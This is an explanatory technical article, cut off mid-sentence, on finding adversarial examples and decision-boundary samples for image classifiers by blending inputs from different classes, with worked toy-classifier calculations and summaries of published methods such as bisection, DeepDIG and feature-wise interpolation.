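# Generating adversarial examples near the decision boundary by interpolating between classes

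## Decision boundaries, adversarial examples and the region between classes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs or scans into healthy and diseased. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from labelled examples. A very small, well-chosen change to an input can make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers look for such inputs to measure how fragile a network is and to train it to resist them. Most search methods start from one correctly classified sample and explore its immediate surroundings. Interpolation methods instead blend samples from different classes, so that the result falls where the network's answer changes from one class to another.

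### Scores, boundaries and a toy classifier

For each input, a classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli et al.) writes this as a function f that takes d numbers and returns L scores. The function divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, each with a single predicted class. The regions of classes i and j meet where their scores tie, f_i(x) = f_j(x), and no other class scores higher. The decision boundary is the set of all such points. A picture with equal, low scores for "ship" and "frog" and a high score for "cat" is not on the boundary, because it lies well inside the cat region.

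Nobody can draw the boundary of a real image classifier. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten classes, measures only 32 by 32 pixels and still consists of 3,072 numbers. A classifier with three features is easier to follow. It has two classes, A and B, and computes

s(x) = 4x1 + x2 − 2.2,

which stands for the score of B minus the score of A. It predicts B when s is positive and A when s is negative, and its boundary is the plane where s = 0. The source sample, which is the one an attacker alters, is a = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Its score is 0.8 + 0.2 − 2.2 = −1.2, so the classifier puts it in A. The guide sample, towards which the source moves, is b = (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), with a score of 3.2 + 0.8 − 2.2 = 1.8, so it falls in B. Both answers are correct. The first feature counts four times as much as the second. The third has no effect at all, although a and b differ in it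 as much as in the other two.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier get it wrong, usually by a change too small to affect what a person sees. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term and reported that examples made against one network tend to fool others, even those with different settings or training samples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with a picture of a panda and an altered copy that looks identical to the eye but that the network no longer classifies as a panda. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers have the same problem, so depth is not the only cause, and a linear toy model can demonstrate it.

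A robustness test sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature, while the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the common budgets as 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range.

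The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different changes. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255, the L-infinity maximum, produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. The L2 budget allows an attacker to change one value by half its range, which exceeds the L-infinity budget.

In the toy classifier, the source crosses the boundary when its score rises by 1.2. Adding ε to both x1 and x2 raises the score by 5ε, so the boundary is 0.24 away in L-infinity. The shortest L2 path to the boundary follows (4, 1, 0), the direction in which the score increases fastest, and has length 1.2/√17, or about 0.29. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the source has no adversarial example because the highest score within reach is −0.7.

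### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training makes the search for such inputs part of the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a training input, y is its correct label, and θ are the network's parameters. L is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse, and S is the set of changes δ that the budget allows. The attacker looks for the allowed change to x that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses parameters that keep even that loss low (the outer minimum). In practice, the trainer alternates between attacking the current network and updating its parameters on the altered inputs with their original labels.

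The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every feature a small fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, projects the result back into the allowed ball if necessary, and repeats. For the toy source, the gradient points along (4, 1, 0), so PGD adds equal amounts to x1 and x2 until it reaches the budget.

PGD follows the gradient uphill, so it can get stuck at a local maximum where the loss is far below the highest in the ball. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which suggests that gradient methods seldom miss a point with a much higher loss. Their CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 46% against their strongest attack. Robustness has improved since then,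 but with some loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel finds that the most robust of 98 CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024 scores 75.28% at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of parameter-free attacks. It scores 93.6% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

### Searching in a small ball and searching between classes

Searching a small ball around an input for changes that raise the loss is useful because no attack within the budget succeeds if every allowed change leaves the loss low. But the search gives no information about the space outside the ball, which includes most of the space between classes.

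*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance between classes in image datasets. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in L-infinity distance, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031 (8/255). Balls of radius 0.031 around these two images therefore leave a gap of about 0.15. Yang and colleagues also proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists for classes separated in this way. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member, which puts the boundary midway between classes and outside both balls. Trained networks evidently do not put all of their boundary there, because attacks within 8/255 would then hardly ever succeed.

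The alternative is to move the source towards a real, correctly classified sample of another class. The simplest way is a convex combination, a weighted average whose weights are not negative and add up to 1. For a source a and a guide b it is

(1 − t)a + tb,

where the interpolation weight t, between 0 and 1, is the guide's share. (Mixup, a common training method, blends random pairs of samples and their labels with the same formula.) As t grows, the blend travels along the straight line from a to b. Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the reason for looking there: the two ends of the line are in different classes, so the line must cross the boundary at least once. In the toy classifier the score runs from −1.2 to 1.8 and has to pass through zero on the way. The argument needs no gradient and no budget. It needs only scores that change continuously,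 so it holds for a bent path as well as a straight one.

Using real samples as end points also avoids a problem with random points. Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019) note in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* that random points in a space of even 100 dimensions almost never resemble real data, let alone real data near a boundary. They also argue that a boundary far from any data is of little practical interest, because a network learns its regions from the training samples.

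With more than two classes, the guarantee is only that the line leaves the source's region. It may cross other classes' regions before it reaches the guide's. Fawzi and colleagues show a line between two ImageNet photographs, both of which a network placed in the *same* class, that passes through the regions of four other classes.

A crossing point is not necessarily an adversarial example. A boundary sample is any input on or very near the boundary, whether or not the classifier gets it wrong. Guan and Loew call the points they find this way "adversarial examples", but their points, made from photographs of cats and dogs, look like mixtures of the two, so anyone would notice the change. If a blend that has crossed the boundary contains enough of the guide, its new label may even be correct. Conversely, Karimi and colleagues observe that an ordinary adversarial example lies close to the boundary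 but not on it, because the attack has already pushed it across.

### The low-density argument

A crossing point is useful for testing or training only if the network is likely to be wrong around it. Errors are expected there because training data are thought to be sparse near the boundary. *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) states the assumption that samples of one class form clusters, so a boundary should run through the sparsely populated space between them. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, reports that several groups have found adversarial examples to be common in low-density regions, where a network has too few samples to learn an accurate boundary. The survey also describes an attack that starts from samples in such regions and succeeds even against adversarially trained networks.

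*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) measured density more directly. It used generative models, which estimate how probable an image is given the training data, and found adversarial examples mainly in low-probability regions, regardless of the attack or network. *Adversarial Adaptive Neighborhood with Feature Importance-Aware Convex Interpolation* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) combined these ideas to justify searching along a path between well-separated samples of two classes. Such a path must cross the boundary, which lies where data are sparse and adversarial examples are likely, so the search should find them.

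This is plausible but not proven. The clustering assumption describes where a boundary should run, but a given boundary may run elsewhere. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) gives a two-dimensional example where the boundary with the best ordinary accuracy passes through denser data than a more robust boundary would.

A more serious difficulty is that "low density" describes nearly the whole input space. Most arrays of 3,072 numbers look like static. A barely altered panda and a half-and-half blend of a cat and a dog may both be improbable images and yet be far apart. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes a geometric version of this problem, in which real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all images, and a boundary that separates the classes well on the sheet also extends beyond it, where it can lie very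 close to the data. The toy classifier behaves like this if all its training samples lie on the diagonal through a and b. The boundary is about 0.42 from the source in L2 along the diagonal but only 0.29 along (4, 1, 0), which points off the diagonal, so a search confined to the straight line between the two samples would never find the nearer point.

The later failure of the *PixelDefend* defence is another reason for caution. Song and colleagues found that adversarial examples lie in low-density regions, so their defence moved each suspect image back towards the probable region before classifying it. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) presented an attack that cut this to 9%. The finding about where adversarial examples lie may still be right, but moving images to a higher-density region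 was not enough to stop an attacker who knew about the defence.

Li and colleagues also claim that searching between classes yields samples in an "ambiguous region" around the boundary and avoids uncontrolled "blind spots". Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) give some support to the distinction itself in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, which separates adversarial examples that exploit predictive but brittle features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which are quirks of one trained network. They made one set of examples with ordinary PGD and another designed not to fool similar networks, then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training. The ordinary examples kept the attacker's chosen label about 95% of the time, whereas about 86% of the others went back to the label of the source image. Bugs were also more common under small perturbation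 budgets, and larger changes mostly exploited features of the data.

A blend with a real guide adds features that do belong to the other class, so it would probably hit fewer bugs. This is an inference, because Crawford and colleagues tested gradient attacks, not blends.

### How the methods developed

The idea that an adversarial example holds features of two classes at once dates to at least April 2018, when Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues used it in *Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning* (2018) to justify blending pairs of images half and half. They put the blends in a reject class, an extra output for inputs that belong to none of the known classes. That August, in *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018), the same group used blends of correctly classified samples to cover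 the margins around the boundary. In 2019, Karimi and colleagues searched for boundary samples, mainly to study the boundary's shape. FeaCP, the 2021 method of Li, Qi and colleagues, gave every feature its own interpolation weight. *Method and related device for optimizing robustness countermeasure of image classification model*, a patent application from Xi'an Jiaotong University (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), develops feature-wise weights further, with at least four guides for each source. Li, Wu and colleagues consider small-ball search too conservative and object that a single blending weight does not account for how much each feature matters. In the toy classifier, a single weight moves the third feature as far as the first, although the third has no effect on the score.

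## Choosing two samples and finding where the line between them crosses the boundary

A straight line from a source sample to a guide sample of another class must cross the decision boundary. The crossing can lie anywhere along the line, depending on which two samples are paired, and how precisely a method locates it depends on the search.

### Which samples to pair

Most methods discard misclassified samples before pairing. Abbasi and colleagues did so in 2018, and recent work does too. In *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, Sin and Toutounchian (2025) look for counterfactual explanations, the smallest changes to a person's data that would alter a model's prediction about them. They split the data into two classes, drop every sample the model misclassifies, and pair the rest at random.

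Without this filter, the search can fail. Suppose the source in the toy example is a sample of class A at (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). Its score is 0.8, so the classifier wrongly puts it in B, along with every point between it and the guide b, and the line never crosses the boundary. A search for the place where the prediction stops being A then returns the source itself, which is not on the boundary. If the classifier mistakes each end for the other's class, the line does cross, but moving the source towards the guide corrects an error instead of causing one. With more classes, a source that the network mistakes for class C may yield a point on the boundary between C and B instead of the one between A and B.

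The filter also catches some labelling errors. Yang and colleagues found a picture that appears twice in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, once labelled as a 1 and once as a 5. In Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class subset of ImageNet, three pictures each appeared once labelled as a cat and once as a dog. A network assigns identical pictures the same class, so at least one copy in each pair counts as misclassified and the filter removes it.

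A stricter filter keeps a guide only if the network assigns its class at least a threshold probability. For example, the toy classifier places a guide at (0.45, 0.45, 0.45) in B with a score of only 0.05. The line from a to this guide crosses the boundary at t = 0.96, so the boundary sample is nearly a copy of the guide, and anyone would give it the guide's label. The threshold removes such weak guides, but it also loses the guides closest to the boundary. It is also a rough filter, because the gap between a network's output probabilities can be a misleading measure of distance from the boundary, as Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) warn in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*.

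The guide can be a random member of the other class or one near the source. Random guides need no search, and they scatter the crossings over much of the boundary. This spread is useful to Sin and Toutounchian, who collect many boundary samples and then pick the one nearest to the person concerned. Across four datasets, their explanations required changes 5% to 50% smaller in L2 distance than those from existing methods. A nearby guide shortens the line, which keeps the crossing closer to the source and leaves less room for other classes in between.

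Abbasi and colleagues chose the nearest neighbour in the network's latent representation, which here is the output of the last convolutional layer. They considered this more accurate than comparing pixels and less computationally demanding. An experiment that Yang and colleagues designed for another purpose supports the claim about accuracy. The average L-infinity distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to its nearest neighbour with a different label was 0.479, and it was 0.476 after they shuffled the labels at random. By this measure, an image is about as close to other classes as to images in general, so its nearest neighbour in pixels may have little in common with it that matters to a classifier.

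Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, choose the guide's class first. They rank the other classes by their scores at the source, because a class that scores well there is likely to have its boundary nearby. They keep the highest few (five in their tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits) and, in each, pick the training image closest to the source that the network classifies correctly.

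### Midpoint, grid and bisection

Using a fixed t without searching for the crossing takes the least computation. Abbasi and colleagues set t = 0.5 in all their experiments. In the toy classifier, the midpoint (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a score of 0.3, so it is already past the boundary and in B. A midpoint lies on the boundary of a linear classifier only if the two ends have equal and opposite scores, and here the scores are −1.2 and 1.8.

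Guan and Loew instead try every t from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/256 and keep the blend whose output is closest to a tie. On the toy line this picks t = 102/256, where the score is about −0.005. The search takes 257 evaluations of the classifier, and halving the step nearly doubles that number.

Bisection needs far fewer model evaluations. It starts with the whole line, whose ends have different predictions, and evaluates the model at the midpoint. If the prediction there matches the source's, the midpoint replaces the source end. Otherwise, it replaces the guide end. The ends of the shorter line still have different predictions, so a crossing must lie between them, and the step can be repeated.

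| Step | t | Score | Prediction | A crossing lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | B | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.45 | A | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | −0.075 | A | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 0.1125 | B | 0.375 and 0.4375 |

The next midpoint, 0.40625, has a score of 0.01875, and the search converges to t = 0.4, the point (0.44, 0.44, 0.44). Eight steps match the precision of Guan and Loew's grid. Ten steps narrow the interval to less than 0.001, the tolerance that Sin and Toutounchian usually set. The method uses only predicted labels, so it works on models that have no gradients or whose scores are hidden.

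Karimi and colleagues instead stop the search when the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than 0.0001. The two rules can give different results. If the output changes steeply, one class may still be much more probable than the other at each end of a very short interval. The two probabilities can also be nearly equal some distance from the crossing if the output is almost flat there.

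Bisection always ends with two blends, one on each side of the boundary. The network classifies the first the same way as the source and the second differently. Croce and colleagues keep the second, because an attack has to change the network's prediction.

### Third classes and repeated crossings

A third class can interfere with the search. Suppose the toy classifier gives A a score of −s/2, B a score of s/2 and a third class, C, a constant 0.2. The score of B minus that of A is still s. A and B tie at zero at t = 0.4, but C scores higher than both. The predicted class changes from A to C at about t = 0.27 and from C to B at about t = 0.53, so the line never crosses directly from A to B.

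The first midpoint, t = 0.5, falls in C. Karimi and colleagues' algorithm then reports failure, because it searches for a boundary between two named classes. A search that checks only whether the prediction is still A would continue and find the crossing at 0.27. That crossing is good enough for an attacker who wants any wrong answer, but not for someone studying the boundary between A and B.

A line can also cross the same boundary several times. If a two-class network predicts A up to t = 0.1, B from there to 0.2, A again up to 0.6 and B after that, bisection finds A at the midpoint, moves towards the guide and converges to 0.6. It misses the crossing at 0.1, which is much closer to the source. A grid finds all three crossings if its steps are shorter than the narrowest stretch of either class. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggest choosing the step using the network's Lipschitz constant, an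 upper limit on how fast its output can change with distance, so that the output is almost linear between neighbouring grid points.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary examined how often lines between images cross the boundary of a 12-layer network that separates ships from planes in CIFAR-10. The network's inputs are 200 wavelet coefficients (numbers that summarise a picture's coarse and fine detail) instead of pixels. Most lines crossed the boundary once or not at all, and multiple crossings were more common between test images than between training images. About lines between two correctly classified test images of ships, the study found that 11% left the ship region and therefore crossed the boundary at least twice. A single bisection is therefore usually safe in a two-class problem like this one, but it isn't guaranteed to find the nearest crossing.

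### DeepDIG: bisection between two adversarial examples

Third classes are a bigger problem in networks with ten classes. Karimi and colleagues designed DeepDIG (Deep Decision boundary Instance Generation) to avoid them by starting the bisection from two points already close to the boundary. DeepDIG works on one ordered pair of classes, a source class and a target class, in three steps.

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it, learns to turn samples of the source class into targeted adversarial examples, which the classifier assigns to the target class. Its loss is the squared difference between the original x and the rebuilt version A₁(x), plus 0.8 times the classifier's loss for the target label. The first term keeps the picture close to the original and the second pushes it over the boundary.
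2. A second autoencoder takes these examples and learns to bring them back, with the same kind of loss but with the source class as the label. Its outputs, the reverse examples, lie on the source's side again, close to where they crossed.
3. Bisection runs between each targeted example and its reverse example until the two probabilities differ by less than 0.0001.

Karimi and colleagues tested this on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they used two networks and one pair of classes: the digits 1 and 2, trousers and pullovers, and automobiles and birds. The first autoencoder cut the classifier's accuracy on the altered samples to between 0% and 1%, and the second brought it back to at least 99%. They then compared DeepDIG with bisection between real training samples, paired at random or by nearest neighbour in the latent representation. The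 table gives the share of pairs that produced a boundary sample.

| Network | Random pairs | Nearest pairs | DeepDIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 79.3% | 86.5% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 48.5% | 22.5% | 99.2% |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 16.0% | 33.5% | 98.9% |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 30.6% | 8.4% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 12.1% | 13.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 14.0% | 38.5% | 73.7% |

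The failed searches ran into a third class, so bisecting a straight line between a real automobile and a real bird seldom finds the boundary between those two classes. Nearest neighbours did better than random partners in all four convolutional networks, though only slightly in the ResNet, but much worse in both fully connected networks. Whether it helps to pair a source with its nearest neighbour, as is usually advised, seems to depend on how well the latent representation reflects resemblance.

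Karimi and colleagues judged by eye that DeepDIG's samples also looked more like real pictures than blends of real pairs did. They call the blends "sloppy" because trousers and a pullover show through each other. However, DeepDIG's CIFAR-10 samples had lost their colours. Covering every ordered pair of ten classes with DeepDIG also takes 90 runs and 180 trained autoencoders, while bisection between real samples requires no training.

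DeepDIG interpolates between two altered versions of one source sample and uses no real sample from the target class. The resulting boundary sample looks like the source and has few visible features of the target class, so it lacks the mix of features that made blending attractive.

The last step is also useful without the autoencoders. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) splits a classifier into one component per class and uses inputs close to the boundary to calibrate the components. It starts with PGD examples, which have crossed the boundary but may lie far beyond it, then bisects between two inputs with different predictions to get as close to the boundary as required.

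### Measuring how complicated a boundary is

Guan and Loew wanted to predict how well a network would do on new data without setting aside a test set. They hypothesized that, of two networks that fit the training data almost perfectly, the one with the simpler boundary would do better. They collected boundary samples by grid search and measured how the samples spread out.

Their measure starts with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions in which a set of points varies and gives the variance along each as an eigenvalue λ. With n directions, the decision boundary complexity (DBC) score is

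DBC = H(λ₁/Σλ, …, λₙ/Σλ) / log n,

where H is the Shannon entropy, which is zero when one share is 1 and largest when all shares are equal. Points along a single line score 0, and points spread evenly in all directions score 1. Guan and Loew mostly computed it for small patches of boundary. They drew lines from one sample to another of the opposite class and to that sample's nearest neighbours, and scored the resulting group of crossings.

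They ran three experiments. On two well-separated clusters in the plane, a network with 5 parameters had a visibly simpler boundary and a lower score than one with 927 parameters. On breast-cancer records with 30 features, a network with 97.0% test accuracy had a mean score of 0.087 over 2,500 patches, while one with 92.1% accuracy had a mean score of 0.113. On photographs of cats and dogs, three networks with test accuracies of 73.0%, 62.6% and 58.3% had mean scores of 0.850, 0.877 and 0.887. The scores stayed in this order for every patch size they tried, from 3 to 30 neighbours.

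The differences between the scores are statistically solid, but the link with accuracy is based on only five networks. Two networks would fall in the right order by chance half the time, and three would do so one time in six. Guan and Loew also acknowledge that a low score does not prove that a boundary is simple, because samples from a lumpy boundary may happen to line up. They add that scores from different datasets are not comparable.

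Another problem is that the score depends on the spread of the samples as well as the shape of the boundary. The toy classifier's boundary is a flat plane in three dimensions, so boundary samples spread evenly across it have two equal eigenvalues and a third of zero, which gives a score of log 2/log 3, or 0.63. An equally flat boundary in 30 dimensions could score 0.99. Comparing networks on the same data removes only part of this effect, because the crossings fall in different places for each network.

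Karimi and colleagues measured complexity differently, and their results fit poorly with the hypothesis. They drew lines between pairs of boundary samples and counted how often the prediction switched along each line. A flat boundary would produce few switches. On MNIST, the prediction switched at 3.7% of the steps for the convolutional network and 1.8% for the fully connected one. On FashionMNIST, the figures were 3.5% and 1.7%. The convolutional networks had more complicated boundaries by this measure, yet they were slightly more accurate on test images (98.75% against 97.57% on MNIST, and 89.11% against 88.24% on FashionMNIST). The two studies used different measures, and their networks fit the training data to different degrees, so these results do not refute Guan and Loew, but they make a general rule doubtful.

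### How far a blend moves from its source

In robustness research, a boundary sample usually counts as adversarial only if its change from the source fits within a small perturbation budget. If t is the guide's share of the blend, each feature changes by t times the difference between source and guide, so the L-infinity size of the change is t times the L-infinity distance between them. The largest t allowed is therefore the L-infinity budget divided by that distance.

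The table applies this to the distances Yang and colleagues measured between training images with different labels, after removing a few duplicates and very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. The "average" column is the mean distance from an image to its nearest neighbour of another class. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Closest pair | Average | Largest t, closest pair | Largest t, average |
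|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.990 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.264 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.479 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.492 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

For a typical CIFAR-10 image, even the guide nearest in pixels can make up only 6% of the blend before the change exceeds the budget. A half-and-half blend of the same pair changes some colour value by 0.24, nearly eight times the budget, and a random guide is even farther away. Similarly, the toy pair's two samples are 0.6 apart, so a budget of 0.1 allows t up to only 0.17, short of the crossing at 0.4.

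A few crossings may fall within the budget, where a network is unusually fragile in the direction of a guide. The rest are only boundary samples, and enlarging the budget to cover them would not obviously help. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) tested whether the smallest distance between classes was a ​good basis for choosing the size of the changes made during training. On CIFAR-10, the best overall accuracy came from changes less than a fifth of the size based on that distance, but on two-dimensional data it came from changes about twice that size.

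Some boundary samples lie very close to a source, but finding them means searching in all directions. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary search for them by minimising the distance to the source, subject to the two class probabilities being equal and no other class scoring higher. For one image they found a boundary sample at an L2 distance of 0.178. An attack that maximised the probability of the wrong label within a distance of 0.5 stopped at 0.494, which made the network look less fragile than it was. For another image the closest boundary sample they found was 2.14 away, so the same attack had no chance of success.

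A blend can serve as the starting point for such a search. Croce and colleagues bisect the line to each guide and then look for smaller changes nearby. Their method uses the fact that many common networks are piecewise linear, which means the input space divides into a huge number of regions and the network is linear within each. Finding the smallest change that reaches the boundary within a single region is a convex problem, which a computer can solve reliably. The attack samples a point near its best result so far, solves the problem for that point's region, keeps any improvement, and repeats up to 500 times.

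On an MNIST network adversarially trained against L-infinity changes, PGD with 10,000 restarts left an accuracy of 53.6% at an L2 budget of 2.0. The attack by Croce and colleagues lowered it to 3.2%. Most of the improvement comes from the local search, which can also start from another attack's result, but the example shows that a blend far outside the budget can lead to an adversarial example inside it.

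### Image density along the line

The low-density argument for blending assumes that real images become rare between classes. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) measured this along straight lines in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*. They trained generative models that estimate an image's probability and can also classify it, and rejected inputs below a set probability threshold as not real images. They then drew lines between real images from different classes, using only end points that the model classified correctly and accepted as real.

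On MNIST, the result matched the assumption. Across 1,487 pairs, the estimated probability fell towards the middle of the line, and all 100 sampled blends stayed above the threshold on only 0.5% of the lines. On CIFAR-10, however, the blends from 1,179 pairs were on average slightly more probable than the real images at the ends, and all of them passed a threshold that rejects more than a fifth of real CIFAR-10 test images.

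To find out why, Fetaya and colleagues put MNIST digits on backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10 pictures. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but its probabilities along the lines now behaved as they had on CIFAR-10. The class determines most of the pixels in a plain digit but little of the detail in a photograph, so a model can predict a photograph's pixels well even if its predictions depend little on whether the picture shows a cat, a dog or both.

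The CIFAR-10 result probably reflects a fault in the models, since few people would take a half-cat, half-dog for a typical photograph. Even so, this kind of measurement does not support the low-density argument on the images where it matters most. Song and colleagues used generative models to show that ordinary adversarial examples are improbable, but that finding does not carry over to blends.

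The boundary attack, which needs no gradients, starts from a real image of the target class and moves towards the source image while keeping the prediction wrong. When Fetaya and colleagues adapted it to avoid rejection as well, it succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image they tried and on no MNIST image. They suggest this is because the attack has to pass through images between the two classes, which the MNIST model rejects and the CIFAR-10 model does not.

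### Blends that people find ambiguous too

The blend often has no single obvious correct label, which makes a large change matter more. If people cannot agree on whether a picture shows a 3 or a 7, neither answer can count as an error, and a network is not wrong to give the two similar probabilities.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tested how often this happens. They used an image generator to draw digits on which one classifier was undecided or two classifiers disagreed, and asked people which digit they saw. After exclusions, they had 116,715 answers from 246 participants on 19,943 images. People gave clearly varied answers for more than half the images. For nearly 80% of them, at least four in five answers named one of the two intended digits. The generated images resembled real handwriting, so pixel blends, in which one picture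 shows through another, may well be harder to read.

People and networks are not uncertain about quite the same pictures, however. For one network that Wei and colleagues tested, the correlation between its uncertainty and people's was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after they trained the network further on the human answers.

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, located human and classifier boundaries on a common scale. They blended the numerical codes of the phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit" in different proportions, and an image generator turned the blends into 300 pictures. People switched from "duck" to "rabbit" near the middle of the scale. Eight image classifiers mostly switched earlier, favouring "rabbit", and more abruptly. A second series, from elephant to rabbit, showed a similar but smaller difference.

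Most people call the pictures between the two switching points ducks, but a classifier calls them rabbits. These are errors by any ordinary standard, even though the change from the original duck is large and obvious. Ambiguity is therefore a reason to check the label of each blend rather than discard them all. The classifier's boundary can't determine the correct label, because it may not be where people are undecided.

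The correct label hardly matters for some purposes. Karimi and colleagues compared all 45 pairs of MNIST digits and found that, among the boundaries between 0 and other digits, the 0–9 boundary was the most complicated and the 0–5 boundary the least. They propose using such comparisons to decide which classes need more training data. A counterfactual explanation also requires only the point where the model's prediction changes, whether or not that prediction is correct.

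Each training sample needs a target, but the target can represent uncertainty. Abbasi and colleagues assigned their midpoints to a reject class, which avoids choosing between the two original labels. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary report that adding boundary samples to the training data could raise their ship-and-plane network's test accuracy from 84% to nearly 95%. This accuracy was measured on unaltered images, so it does not show that the network became harder to attack.

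## Giving each feature its own interpolation weight

Feature-wise interpolation replaces the single weight t of a straight-line blend with a separate weight for each feature:

xᵢ = (1 − tᵢ)aᵢ + tᵢbᵢ, with every tᵢ between 0 and 1.

A CIFAR-10 picture then has 3,072 weights instead of one. Setting them all equal gives the straight line again.

When Li and colleagues proposed FeaCP, they objected that attacks that only optimise a loss do not clearly constrain how a sample is generated, which makes the samples hard to interpret and to reuse for repairing a model. A 2026 patent application with the same first-named author sets out a fuller procedure.

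### Generating a sample step by step

The claims of the patent application describe these steps:

1. Choose at least four guides from classes other than the source's. The network must classify each guide with a confidence above a preset threshold.
2. Give the source and every guide a vector of coefficients, with one entry for each dimension of the image.
3. Multiply each picture by its coefficient vector, entry by entry, and add up the results.
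4. Search for the coefficients that give the highest classification loss. The objective also contains one weight per guide, so the search alternates. It holds the coefficients fixed and updates the guide weights from each guide's classification loss. Then it holds the guide weights fixed, updates the coefficients with an optimiser that keeps each one within set limits (a box constraint), and normalises them.
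5. Stop after a preset number of rounds or when the objective meets a stopping condition, and blend the pictures with the final weights.

Leaving the guide weights aside, the blend of a source a with k guides is

x = c₀ ⊙ a + c₁ ⊙ b₁ + … + cₖ ⊙ bₖ,

where ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. In every dimension, the coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1. With one guide, c₁ is the vector of weights tᵢ and c₀ is what remains.

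A pixel might have raw coefficients of 0.6 for the source and 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 for four guides. The simplest way to normalise them is to divide by their sum, 2, which gives 0.3, 0.45, 0.15, 0.1 and 0. If the pixel's values in the five pictures are 0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its value in the blend is 0.535. The next pixel has its own five coefficients and may take most of its value from a different guide. A CIFAR-10 picture with four guides has 15,360 coefficients, and normalising leaves 12,288 of them free.

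The guide weights, by contrast, apply to whole pictures. If the objective were just the average of the losses under these weights, the search would put all the weight on one guide, because a weighted average can't be larger than the largest value in it. The objective also contains a "balance coefficient", which may be meant to prevent this.

The loss compares the network's prediction with a label, presumably the source's, since in the claims, the samples drawn around the result for fine-tuning are later given that label. Any wrong prediction raises this loss, so the procedure does not target a particular class, and the blend can end up in a class that none of the guides belongs to.

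### From a segment to a box

With one guide and a single weight, the reachable blends form the segment from a to b. With separate weights, each xᵢ can take any value between aᵢ and bᵢ regardless of the other features, so the reachable blends fill an axis-aligned box with a and b at opposite corners. For the toy pair, this box is the cube from 0.2 to 0.8 in each feature, and the segment is a diagonal of the cube.

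The same reasoning works for several guides. A weighted average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it or higher than the largest, so each feature of the blend stays between the smallest and largest values that the samples have in that feature. Every value in between is reachable, because the two samples with the extreme values can be blended in any proportion, and this choice puts no restriction on the next feature. The reachable set is again a box:

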